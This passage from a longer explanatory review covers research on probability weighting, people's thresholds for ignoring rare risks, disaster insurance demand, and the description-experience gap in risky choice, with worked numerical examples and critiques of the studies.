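If vague thinking bends the curve, people who are less sure of their answers should show more distortion. Enke and Graeber tested this in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In the main experiment on gambles, 500 people gave the sure amount they considered equal to a chance of winning between $15 and $25. They then said how certain they were that the gamble's true worth to them lay within 50 cents of that amount. Enke and Graeber call this doubt about one's own decision cognitive uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about the gamble's outcome.

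People reported some doubt about 83% of their valuations. Where they reported none, the median valuation showed essentially no probability weighting. Valuations became less sensitive to probability as doubt increased. An extra percentage point of probability raised the valuation by an average of 0.73% of the prize when people had no doubt, but by only about 0.40% when their doubt was 50%. Because 0.73 is well below 1, some distortion remains on average even among confident answers, although it does not appear in the median.

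A correlation like this could arise if careless people both gave poor valuations and admitted to doubt. Enke and Graeber therefore also made some gambles harder to think about by replacing a plain percentage with a calculation, such as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%, which equals 10%. Reported doubt rose by 45%, and the curve became flatter. People's taste for risk presumably did not change when they had to do arithmetic, so this is strong evidence that difficulty can cause distortion. It doesn't show that difficulty causes all the distortion seen with plain percentages.

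The same link between doubt and shrinkage appeared when people worked out probabilities from evidence and when they forecast the stock market. In the evidence task, their default was very close to 50%. In a summary for a general audience, Enke and Graeber describe how Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 30% to 95%, and Obama called it "50:50". Enke and Graeber take such answers to mean roughly "I don't know".

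Their account doesn't explain where the default comes from. They tried to shift the default by dividing the same problem into ten possible outcomes instead of two, and got mixed results.

### Recent experience and the ends of the scale

*On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) argues that people judge probabilities more precisely when they are used to them. It applies a principle from neuroscience called efficient coding, which holds that the brain has limited capacity and so represents most accurately the values it expects to meet most often. A person who regularly deals with chances near 50% should notice the difference between 50% and 51%, while someone used to chances of 5% or 95% might not.

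In one experiment, 750 people valued gambles that paid $25 or nothing, and 532 remained in the analysis after checks for attention and consistency. Everyone first trained by valuing 30 gambles whose probabilities came from a particular range. Groups that had trained on different ranges then valued the same six test gambles. In tests with chances between 38% and 62%, an extra percentage point raised valuations by about $0.30 among people who had trained on middling chances, but by only $0.18 among those who had trained on extreme ones. Training on low chances made people about three times as sensitive to differences between 11% and 31% as training on middling ones did. For high chances, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

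The weighting curve changed after about ten minutes of practice, so it does not represent a fixed taste. Simple shrinkage does not explain the change either, because a prior centered on 50% should pull answers toward 50% and make people less sensitive to differences in that region, but they became more sensitive. Frydman and Jin's explanation therefore also requires the brain to adjust its precision.

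In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) dispute this last point. Their model includes a prior and two other sources of distortion.

One explanation is that errors in judging a probability can't go past the ends of the scale. Suppose a person's impression of a 1% chance is off by three percentage points, too high half the time and too low the other half. When it is too high, she reads the chance as 4%. When it is too low, she can't read it as −2%, so she treats it as zero. Her readings average 2%, twice the true figure. Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff offer this kind of effect as their main explanation in *Probability Weighting Arises from Boundary Repulsions of Cognitive Noise* (2025). Tong and colleagues object that the effect should be strongest at exactly 0% and 100%, where the usual curve has no distortion.

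The other source is uneven precision. If people perceive chances near 0% precisely and middling chances vaguely, an impression of 5% is more likely to come from a higher true chance than a lower one, so the best guess is above 5%. Tong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 86 people who judged dots, 75 who priced gambles and 153 who chose between gambles. The model did not assume any pattern of precision, and in all three cases it fit best when people were most precise near 0% and 100%. It also did better than its rivals at predicting answers that had not been used to fit it, which matters because such a flexible model could fit almost anything.

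They then showed 26 people dot displays in which two particular percentages came up especially often. People's estimates shifted toward those percentages, as a prior would imply, but were still most precise near the ends of the scale. According to Tong and colleagues, if precision had followed the prior, the estimates would have shifted away from the common percentages. It is unclear how quickly precision adapts, because the two teams used different tasks and judging dots may not be much like pricing gambles. Both sets of results still suggest that recent experience affects how people perceive a probability.

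### The same pattern without risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared ordinary lotteries with riskless versions called mirrors. For example, a lottery offered a 10% chance of $25, and its mirror paid 10% of $25 for certain. Both appeared as 100 boxes that each held some amount of money. A lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random, while a mirror's payment depended on all the boxes together, so people could work it out in advance.

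A mirror of this lottery is worth exactly $2.50 and carries no risk, so no taste for risk could justify valuing it differently. Yet on average people valued mirrors almost the same as lotteries, overvaluing them when the percentage was small and undervaluing them when it was large. People who showed this pattern most strongly for mirrors also tended to show it most strongly for lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated things rather than from risk.

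Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. 75% of the participants had made at least one error on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. These participants gave very noisy answers, and they valued an option below a plainly worse one at 5 to 10 times the rate in earlier studies. Their answers also accounted for the match between lotteries and mirrors. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median participant did not show the pattern for mirrors. Banki and colleagues inferred that many participants had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. On the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that Oprea's paper doesn't explain how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory.

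In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answered that the pattern survives in the error-free group when measured by the mean instead of the median, and that the median summarizes these data poorly. Both sides can be right about the numbers. If six people value a $2.50 mirror correctly and four value it at $8, the median is $2.50 but the mean is $4.70.

The mean can also mislead. Valuations of a $2.50 mirror can be too low by at most $2.50 but too high by as much as $22.50, so random errors will raise the average for small percentages and lower it for large ones, even if nobody has a systematic bias. Wilcox (2016) showed that something similar can happen with real lotteries. If a person always obeys expected utility theory but her attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, her average valuations can look exactly as if she had a weighting curve.

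In a shorter reply on the blog, Oprea also denied that he was rejecting prospect theory. He accepts it as a description of what people do and is asking why they do it. His experiment shows that the pattern can occur without risk, which is important, but it can't show that lotteries produce the pattern for the same reason. The critics' point about comprehension raises serious doubt about the size of his effect. It is a weaker objection to the noise account in general, because Enke and Graeber screened out people who failed their comprehension questions and still found that doubt and difficulty flattened the curve.

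Imprecise thinking probably explains a good part of the weighting curve for ordinary laboratory gambles. We don't know how much of the curve would remain if people understood the odds perfectly, but that part would be the most likely to reflect a real preference.

### Predictions below 1%

These explanations agree fairly well for chances between 5% and 95%, but they can disagree completely about rare disasters. Even a single formula can give opposite answers if we change its assumptions. Every column of the table uses the log-odds formula with a slope of 0.6. The middle column adds a lower limit, based on the proposal in *The Bounded Rationality of Probability Distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2020) that the mind can represent only a limited range of log odds. The limit of 1 in 1,000 and the low anchor in the last column are invented for the example.

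| Stated chance | Anchor of 50% | Anchor of 50%, lower limit of 1 in 1,000 | Anchor of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.063% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% | 1.6% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.025% | 1.6% | 0.00025% |

With an anchor of 50%, a one-in-a-million chance gets about 250 times its proper weight. With the lower limit, it gets about 16,000 times, because the person can't distinguish it from 1 in 1,000. The person in the last column expects disasters to be extremely unlikely, so she gives a 1% chance about one sixteenth of its proper weight. In an insurance company's records, she would look like someone who ignores floods. Shrinkage can therefore cause neglect as well as overweighting, depending on what people expect before they hear the figure.

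Enke and Graeber's simpler formula gives absurdly high values for tiny chances if λ stays at 0.8. A one-in-a-million chance of $20 would be worth about $1.72. They found that people feel less doubt about chances near 0% and 100%, so λ should rise toward 1 there and reduce the overvaluation. They used no chance below 1%, so how fast λ rises below that point is unknown. Efficient coding implies that an actuary who works with tiny probabilities will tell them apart better than most people. But Frydman and Jin's test gambles went no lower than 11%, and Oprea's 100 boxes could not represent any chance between zero and 1%.

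The study of causes of death did cover much rarer events, including some that killed only a few Americans a year. It supports shrinkage in people's beliefs about events that rare, but it doesn't show how much weight people would give such a small chance if they knew it.

Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function* that people sort events into "not happening", "a chance" and "happening", and that the curve is steep near its ends because events change category there. On this view, how someone responds to a 1 in 100,000 risk depends mostly on which category she puts it in. She may treat it much like a 1% risk if she counts it as "a chance", but she will do nothing about it if she counts it as "not happening".

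## Thresholds below which people ignore a risk

Psychologists and economists often describe the neglect of unlikely events with a threshold rule. A person treats an event as impossible if she judges its probability to be below her neglect threshold, p*. Otherwise, she considers how bad the event would be and what protection would cost. The threshold may be an exact figure but is more often a vague sense of what is too unlikely to bother with. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, call it the threshold level of concern.

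Under a threshold rule, a person ignores a risk if she believes its probability is below some level. She might therefore ignore the risk of a flood because her threshold is high or because she underestimates the chance. An accurate flood map could change her mind only if she has underestimated the chance.

### Cutting off by probability or by expected loss

Suppose a homeowner ignores any risk below a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Her garden shed is worth $500, her house is worth $500,000, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of burning down this year. She therefore ignores both risks. She would ignore the risk to the house even if it were worth $50 million, because she dismisses the risk before considering the house's value.

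Now suppose she instead ignores any risk with an expected loss of less than $20 a year. The expected loss is 10 cents for the shed and $100 for the house, so she ignores the shed and looks into insuring the house. Under this rule, she will consider a big enough loss however unlikely it is, which the probability rule doesn't ensure. The probability rule also has her consider trivial risks, such as a 1 in 10 chance of losing a $5 umbrella, where the expected loss is only 50 cents.

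The expected-loss rule takes more work because a person has to roughly estimate both the probability and the damage before dismissing a risk. That may be why people would use the cruder rule, whether or not philosophers conclude that a rational person could adopt it.

Under the probability rule, whether a person ignores a risk also depends on how she divides it up. If the homeowner faces ten hazards, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of destroying her house, she will ignore each one, even though their combined chance is about 1 in 200, well above her threshold.

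Dividing a risk by time has the same effect. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) suggests this is one reason fewer than 20% of American motorists wore seat belts at the time. A fatal accident happened about once in 3.5 million trips and a disabling injury about once in 100,000, so a driver who thought about one trip at a time could find both risks negligible. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury is about 33%.

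Considering 40,000 trips together instead of one at a time shouldn't change the decision of a driver who weighs the time spent buckling up against the expected benefit, because both grow in proportion. If buckling up takes five seconds, doing it 40,000 times takes about 56 hours. Five seconds against the tiny chance of death on one trip is the same trade-off as 56 hours against a 1% chance over all of them. Only a driver who ignores risks below some threshold has a reason to decide differently when the trips are considered together.

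### Urns and a farm

Paul Slovic and four colleagues reported a series of laboratory experiments on insurance choices in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). They asked people to imagine drawing from urns that each held 1,000 balls. Players who drew a blue ball lost points unless they had paid one point for insurance. One urn had a single blue ball, with a loss of 1,000 points. Another had 250 blue balls, with a loss of 4 points each, and four more urns fell in between. The expected loss from every urn was one point, equal to the premium.

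More participants bought insurance as the loss became more likely and smaller, although a risk-averse player should most want to insure against the 1,000-point loss. The pattern also appeared in a version with eight urns, which ranged from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 points to a 1 in 2 chance of losing 2 points.

However, the players could lose only imaginary points, which wouldn't ruin them, and their instructions were to finish with as few negative points as possible. A player who doesn't insure against the single blue ball will lose nothing 999 times in 1,000, so not insuring is a fairly good plan if she just wants to do well in a game.

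*Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes a farm game from the same research program that is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Players spent five hours at a computer choosing crops, fertilizers and insurance against natural hazards for each simulated year, and their pay depended on their earnings in the game. They too preferred to insure against likely small losses and tended to turn down insurance against unlikely large ones.

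Slovic's team offered two explanations. One was a threshold, and the other was that each further point lost hurts a little less than the one before, as in prospect theory's value function. With the exponent of 0.88 from the 1992 version, losing 1,000 points feels only about 437 times as bad as losing one. If a player weights probabilities at their stated values, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss bothers her 0.44 times as much as paying the one-point premium. A 1 in 4 chance of losing 4 points bothers her 0.85 times as much. Neither policy quite seems worth buying, but the second comes much closer, so even without a threshold, more people will buy it if their judgments vary a little.

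It is hard to tell from a group's purchases which of these explanations is right. A person with a threshold starts buying once the probability reaches a particular level. But if people's thresholds range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, the share who buy will climb gradually as the probability rises.

Better evidence comes from experiments in *Disaster Insurance Protection*, a 1978 book by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues. The researchers also held the expected loss constant while making the loss rarer and larger. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami report that insurance take-up dropped dramatically below a certain probability, whether the premium was fair, unfair or subsidized. We would expect such a sharp drop if most people had similar thresholds.

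When participants explained their choices, many said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic find this understandable because they think people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not lead productive lives if they worried about every remote threat.

Participants also gave a reason that doesn't involve a threshold. They thought of insurance as an investment, so a policy that never paid out seemed a waste of money. Someone who thinks this way may have considered the risk of a flood carefully and still prefer a policy that often pays small claims. This preference could also help explain why low deductibles are popular.

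### Households in flood and earthquake areas

The 1978 book also reported a face-to-face survey of 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California. About half had insurance, which allowed the researchers to compare insured and uninsured households but means the sample doesn't show how common insurance was.

Many homeowners did not know they could buy disaster insurance or were wrong about its terms. Many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it might do. Even those with firm views about losses and premiums often chose differently than expected utility theory would predict from those views, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

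Most of the people interviewed said they expected no federal aid after a disaster, so uninsured households were probably not counting on the government to rescue them. Slovic and colleagues add that most seemed not to have considered how they would recover. If so, some may have made up their answer about aid on the spot, but they can hardly have been relying on aid they had never thought about.

Kunreuther and his coauthors inferred that most homeowners in these areas treated a disaster as unlikely enough to ignore. In the book's foreword, the economist Kenneth Arrow agreed that much of the problem was "lack of interest on the part of purchasers" rather than a shortage of insurance.

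The survey supports this interpretation but doesn't establish it. A household that has never heard of flood insurance may be quite worried about floods. But someone who has already dismissed the danger has no reason to find out about insurance, so not knowing about insurance could be a result of ignoring the risk as well as a cause. Interviews at a single point in time can't show which came first.

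### Bids that split into two groups

In the urn experiments, people said whether they would buy insurance at a given price. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) instead had participants bid for insurance against losses of $4 and $40. When the chance of loss was 1%, participants split into those who bid nothing and those who bid far more than the expected loss of 4 or 40 cents.

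The split persisted over 50 rounds. People may not learn much from repetition at these odds, because someone who faces a 1% chance of loss each round has about a 61% chance of going all 50 rounds without one.

An average of such bids can hide both errors, much as a single weighting curve misrepresents a divided group. Suppose ten people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40. Six bid nothing and four bid $1 each. The average bid is 40 cents, which equals the fair premium, so the group looks sensible even though six people ignored the risk and four bid two and a half times the fair premium. An insurer who relied on the average and charged 40 cents would sell only four policies, each to someone willing to pay 60 cents more.

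The average is also a poor measure of a warning's effect. If a leaflet raised the average bid from 40 to 50 cents, one more person might have started to take the risk seriously, which would be an improvement. Or the four who already overpaid might now be willing to pay $1.25, which would make their error worse. Researchers need to report the share of zero bids and the size of the other bids separately.

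When the average loss is only a few cents, people may bid nothing because they can't be bothered. But *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large monetary stakes and very small probabilities, and again many people would pay nothing while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When participants received only vague information about the probability, fewer bid zero and the rest bid more. Raising the vague probability a thousandfold hardly changed the bids. The people who paid seem to have responded much more to the existence of a danger than to its likelihood.

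### Experiments that found the opposite

Other researchers have offered people similar choices and found more demand for insurance against rare, large losses. For *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil gave 118 students in Vienna a questionnaire with the same probabilities as the six urns. He replaced points with money and urns with the average number of losses per thousand, which is how insurers often express risk. The table shows his results when the premium was fair.

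| Chance of loss | Points lost in the 1977 urns | Money lost in Theil's version | Students who chose insurance in Theil's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the 1977 preference was an artefact of the experiment's design. To find out which features mattered, he combined his data with three groups from earlier studies, for a total of 491 people and more than 2,900 decisions. Purchases correlated with the use of money instead of points and with how the questions expressed probabilities, but not with whether people saw the questions together or one at a time.

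This analysis covers many decisions, but the people who made them came from only four groups. Those groups also differed in country, year and instructions, and any of these differences could have produced the correlations. Henri Loubergé and Jean-François Outreville had tested the order of questions more directly by using two versions of one questionnaire. People who saw mixed, separate questions preferred to insure against rare, large losses, whereas people who saw the questions grouped in order showed no clear preference. That comparison is better evidence about grouping than Theil's correlation, although Theil's students saw grouped questions and still preferred to insure against the rare losses.

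A 2009 experiment with real money gave a result similar to Theil's. Participants took a quiz, which earned nearly all of them $60, and then made 18 decisions about whether to insure this money. A random draw determined which decision counted. With the expected loss and the insurer's markup held constant, people bought more insurance when the loss was less likely. The researchers concluded that low probability alone cannot explain the low demand for disaster insurance.

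This experiment used baskets of colored balls, so urns can't be enough to produce the 1977 pattern. Real money alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the farm players also had money at stake. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, studied 1,730 people who had money at stake too. They earned money by working on a task and then chose what share of a possible loss to insure, from 0% to 100%, at various probabilities and prices. They bought more insurance when a loss was more likely.

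Jaspersen and colleagues also measured each person's attitude to risk with a separate set of lotteries. Most people showed the usual weighting curve, and those with a more pronounced curve bought somewhat more insurance against unlikely losses. Yet 17 models fitted to the lottery choices, including expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, all predicted how much insurance people bought less accurately than random guesses. Apparently, a person can overweight a small chance in a lottery and still have little interest in insuring against an unlikely loss.

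We can't identify a single feature of these experiments that determines which pattern appears. When people choose a share of the loss, they may roughly match it to the probability, whereas a yes-or-no choice may draw their attention to the worst outcome, but none of the studies described here isolated this effect. The experiments with real money also involved modest losses. If the most a person can lose is $60, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it is an expected loss of 6 cents, and we can't infer much from her response about how she would treat a threat to her house.

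Later evidence has supported the division between people more than it has supported the pattern for the average person. Even in Theil's experiment, which he presented as evidence against the urn results, two students in five turned down fairly priced insurance against the largest loss.

### When ignoring a risk is reasonable

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue in *Neglecting Disaster* that the effort of looking into a risk can act as a threshold. If that effort outweighs the benefit people expect from insurance, they won't investigate, and they will appear to ignore any risk below a certain probability.

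Suppose the couple by the river move to higher ground, where their chance of a $200,000 flood is only 1 in 10,000 a year, an expected annual loss of $20. With $250,000 in wealth and logarithmic utility, they would pay up to about $40 a year for full cover, so buying it at the fair price of $20 would make them about $20 better off. But learning about the risk and comparing policies would take an afternoon, which they value at $50. If they consider only the coming year, the afternoon is worth more to them than the insurance would gain them, so it is reasonable to ignore the risk.

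If one afternoon's work would serve them for 25 years, the total gain is about $500, or about $285 with future benefits discounted at 5% a year. The search pays for itself in the third year. A couple who ask each January whether that year's insurance is worth an afternoon will say no every time, and after 25 years they will have passed up a benefit worth several times the cost.

Their old house by the river had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding. Fair insurance there would have made them about $200 better off in the first year alone, so a $50 search cost does not justify their ignoring the risk.

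This account is circular in one respect, because people must decide whether to investigate before they know what they will find. Suppose the couple on higher ground think there is a 90% chance that their house is completely safe and a 10% chance that it is as exposed as the old one. Investigating then has an expected benefit of about $20 a year, because there is a 10% chance they would discover a need for insurance worth $200 a year to them. If they wrongly think that chance is 0.1%, the expected benefit falls to 20 cents a year, so they will never look and won't get the information that would correct their mistake.

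If people ignore risks because investigating them takes effort, their cut-off should depend on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. Someone who weighs that effort against the likely benefit might look into a threat to her house but ignore an equally likely threat to her shed. The effort of searching can't explain the urn results, because the questionnaire stated the probabilities, although participants may still have been avoiding the effort of thinking. It is a better explanation for how people respond to real disasters, particularly if rarer events are harder to find out about.

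Bartosz Maćkowiak and Mirko Wiederholt extended this reasoning from information to planning in *Inattention to Rare Events*. In their model, people have limited attention, so they prepare mainly for situations they are likely to face. They are least prepared for rare situations that require very different actions from those they take in normal times. This can be the best use of one person's attention and still be bad for society, since other people may suffer when a bank or a power company is unprepared.

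Search costs don't explain why people ignore rare risks if they follow the standard probability weighting curves. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that people with these curves would fully insure against sufficiently unlikely losses even if they faced fixed costs and unfair premiums. For example, someone who follows the 1992 model would pay up to about $146 to insure against a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $200,000, which is more than enough to cover a $20 premium and $50 in search costs. She would pay up to about $395 to insure against a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 million, which has the same expected loss, so the $50 matters less as the loss becomes rarer and larger.

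### Measuring the threshold and counting policies

Later researchers have tried to study the threshold directly. Peter Robinson and Wouter Botzen (2018) examined how the threshold level of concern was related to worry and regret among homeowners in the Netherlands, where dikes make floods rare, but a flood could be disastrous. A link with these feelings would suggest that a person's threshold can vary from one hazard to another.

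Homeowners who didn't buy flood insurance because of the price, or who never got around to it, may later tell researchers that a flood was too unlikely to concern them. To show that the threshold caused the decision, researchers would need to measure it before people decide, or change the probability and see whether people start to buy at the predicted point.

Only about 4% of homeowners in the United States have flood insurance, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the national flood insurance program. Most American homes are outside the high-risk zones, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are making a mistake. Lloyd Dixon and colleagues at the research organization RAND estimated in 2006 that about half of single-family homes inside those zones had flood insurance, compared with about 1% outside.

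Federal rules explain some of the contrast that looks like a threshold at the edge of the zone, where the official chance of a flood is 1% a year. Lenders must require flood insurance for most mortgages inside the zone, so many of the policies there reflect a legal obligation rather than concern about floods. People outside the zone may also take the line to mean that they are safe, even though a house just outside it may have nearly the same risk as one just inside.

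Price doesn't explain well why relatively few people bought flood insurance in the program's early years, when the government heavily subsidized premiums to encourage them to buy it. Lowering premiums can't persuade people who have stopped thinking about floods, though interest often rises after a nearby flood.

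## Rare events learned from experience

Most people learn about floods from the ones they have seen or heard about, not from a stated probability. People who read the odds of a rare event usually choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn the odds by watching what happens often choose as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

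Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give vaccination as an example. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough learn that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor knows the same figures but also remembers her own patients. If she has vaccinated 500 children, there is a 96% chance that none of them had a seizure. She and the parents may disagree about the vaccine even though they accept the same statistics.

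### Description, sampling and feedback

Researchers study the gap with three kinds of laboratory experiment. In a description experiment, participants read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Most of the research on the weighting curve used this method.

In a sampling experiment, a participant sees two unlabeled buttons on a screen. Each press shows her an outcome drawn at random from a hidden lottery. These draws cost nothing and pay nothing, and she can make as many as she likes. She then chooses one button to play for real money.

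In a feedback experiment, she chooses between the buttons many times, and every outcome counts toward her pay. Some versions also show her what the other button would have paid. In versions that don't, she has to press a button to learn about it, which can cost her money. If she avoids a button after an early loss, she may never find out that the loss was unusual.

In *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions* (2003), Greg Barron and Ido Erev had participants choose between two buttons and learn about the payoffs from feedback. In one problem, the first button had an 80% chance of paying 4 points and the second always paid 3. On average, 63% of participants chose the first button. Only 20% had chosen the equivalent gamble when Kahneman and Tversky described it in their 1979 questionnaire. The rare event is winning nothing, and underweighting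 it makes the gamble look better. Barron and Erev found a similar pattern with losses. People chose a 10% chance of losing 32 points over a sure loss of 3 points 60% of the time, although the gamble's expected loss was slightly higher.

The comparison with 1979 isn't quite fair, because someone who plays many rounds can expect good and bad luck to average out, so she might sensibly accept a repeated gamble that she would refuse to play once. Hertwig's team therefore used the sampling set-up, in which people choose only once. They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the problems, and half sampled outcomes by pressing buttons. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage in the table comes from 25 people.

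| Riskier option | Alternative | Chose the riskier option after reading the odds | Chose the riskier option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
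| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rarest outcome less weight than the readers did, though the difference in the second problem was not statistically significant.

The third problem most resembles an insurance decision, with the sure loss of 3 as the premium and the loss of 32 as the disaster. Among the readers, 64% took the sure loss, compared with only 28% of the samplers.

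The researchers counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and the lowest probability they used was 2.5%. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show how people respond to the rarest disasters, although one of the causes it revealed becomes stronger as events get rarer.

### Samples that miss the event

The students made a median of only 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is

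(1 − p)^n.

An event with a 10% chance of occurring on each trial has a 21% chance (0.9^15) of never appearing in 15 trials, and a 48% chance of never appearing in seven. In the fifth problem, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32-point prize, so as far as they knew, the button always gave zero points.

Making more observations doesn't help much when the event is very rare. Someone who observes a 1 in 1,000 risk 80 times has a 92% chance of never seeing the event.

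Small samples can also lead some people to overestimate a rare risk. Suppose 1,000 people each observe this risk 80 times and treat the frequency they see as its probability. About 923 of them will never see the event and will conclude that it can't happen. The other 77 will see it at least once and conclude that its probability is at least 1 in 80, more than 12 times the true figure. The average of all 1,000 estimates will be about right, even though every individual estimate is wrong. Sampling alone can therefore produce a population in which many people ignore a risk and a few greatly overestimate it.

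The students' choices followed what they had seen. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 students saw the loss less often than expected from its probability, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six took it.

They may have stopped so early, even though further draws were free, because small samples make choices feel easier. Ralph Hertwig and Timothy Pleskac have suggested that this happens because small samples exaggerate the difference between the options. A student who has drawn seven zeros from one button and seven threes from the other has an easy choice. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which combined 80 data sets on choices from experience, supports this idea. The average payoffs that people saw in their samples typically differed by about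 40%, while the options in description experiments differed by about 19%.

Higher stakes can make people search longer. In one experiment in the review, participants typically made 33 draws when the researchers multiplied the payments by ten, and 11 otherwise. A person who makes 33 draws has a 97% chance of seeing a 1 in 10 event at least once, but only a 3% chance of seeing a 1 in 1,000 event.

### Recent outcomes and remembered cases

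Some people see a rare event and still give it little weight. One possible reason is recency, a tendency to rely more on the latest outcomes than on earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues divided each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, and checked which button had done better in each. Students' final choices matched the better button from the later half 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

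Relying mostly on recent experience makes a small sample even smaller. A 1% yearly chance of flooding means about a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, but a homeowner who considers only the last five years has about a 5% chance of finding a flood in them.

Later studies disagreed about recency, and Wulff and colleagues found a likely reason. The effect appeared when participants decided when to stop drawing, but disappeared when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Poor memory doesn't explain this well, since the fixed samples tended to be longer and should have been harder to remember. Perhaps people stop as soon as one button looks clearly better, so their latest draws agree with their choice. Wulff's team point out that stopping this way cannot by itself make people underweight rare events.

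People may also decide by recalling a few past cases. Suppose a player has played 200 rounds with a button that has a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 points, and has seen the loss about ten times. Before each choice, she recalls five rounds at random. There is a 77% chance that none of them includes a loss, so she will usually think the button is safe. If a researcher asked how often she had lost 20 points, she might still answer correctly. More rounds would improve that answer but wouldn't change her choices, because she would still recall only five.

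Experiments by Erev and others suggest that this kind of experience can override a description. When people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, those who start from a description tend to prefer the sure loss at first, but they switch to preferring the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. They knew about the large loss from the description, so ignorance of it can't explain the switch. We can't tell from the switch alone whether they relied on the latest rounds or on a few that came to mind, because after so few rounds these are nearly the same.

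### The objection that people lack information

Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* that missing information explains almost all of the gap. On their view, a student who has drawn only zeros doesn't know that a chance of 32 points exists, so she isn't underweighting it.

They illustrate this with the last problem in the table. If 100 people draw eight times from each button, about 82 will see only zeros from the button with the 32-point prize. About 73 of them will also see the other button pay 3 at least once, so they will seem to be choosing between a button that never pays and one that sometimes does. Anyone in that position would choose the button that sometimes pays, whatever their attitude to small probabilities.

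Fox and Hadar then reanalyzed the original data. Prospect theory failed to predict most of the choices from sampling when they applied it to the true probabilities, but it predicted most of them when they used the frequencies each student had actually seen, about as well as it predicted the choices from description. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The median correlation between these estimates and the frequencies the students had seen was 0.97. Prospect theory agreed with 63% of choices when applied to the students' estimates, but only 40% when applied to the true probabilities.

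This is good evidence that sampling error caused much of the original result, but weaker evidence that people give experienced probabilities the same weight as stated ones. With two options, random guessing would match about half the choices, so a 63% match leaves many choices unexplained. The median student's estimates were also off by an average of six percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters for an 80% chance, but it is more than twice the size of a 2.5% chance.

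In a later paper, *Information Asymmetry in Decision from Description versus Decision from Experience*, Hadar and Fox (2009) argued that much of the gap arises because people who read a description know which outcomes are possible and which are certain, while people who sample do not. Someone who has drawn 3 from a button ten times in a row can't be sure that the next draw will also be 3.

In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) argued that people underweight rare events for reasons beyond sampling error. The best way to test this is to show everyone each outcome exactly as often as its probability implies. Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart did so in 2009 by having participants draw from a fixed set of outcomes without replacement, and still found gaps of 18.7 and 22.7 percentage points in two experiments.

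Other researchers recorded the frequencies that one participant had seen and described them to another. Both then have the same information, but the comparison can be pointless. If the first participant never saw the rare prize, the second chooses between nothing for certain and 3 for certain, so both choose the 3.

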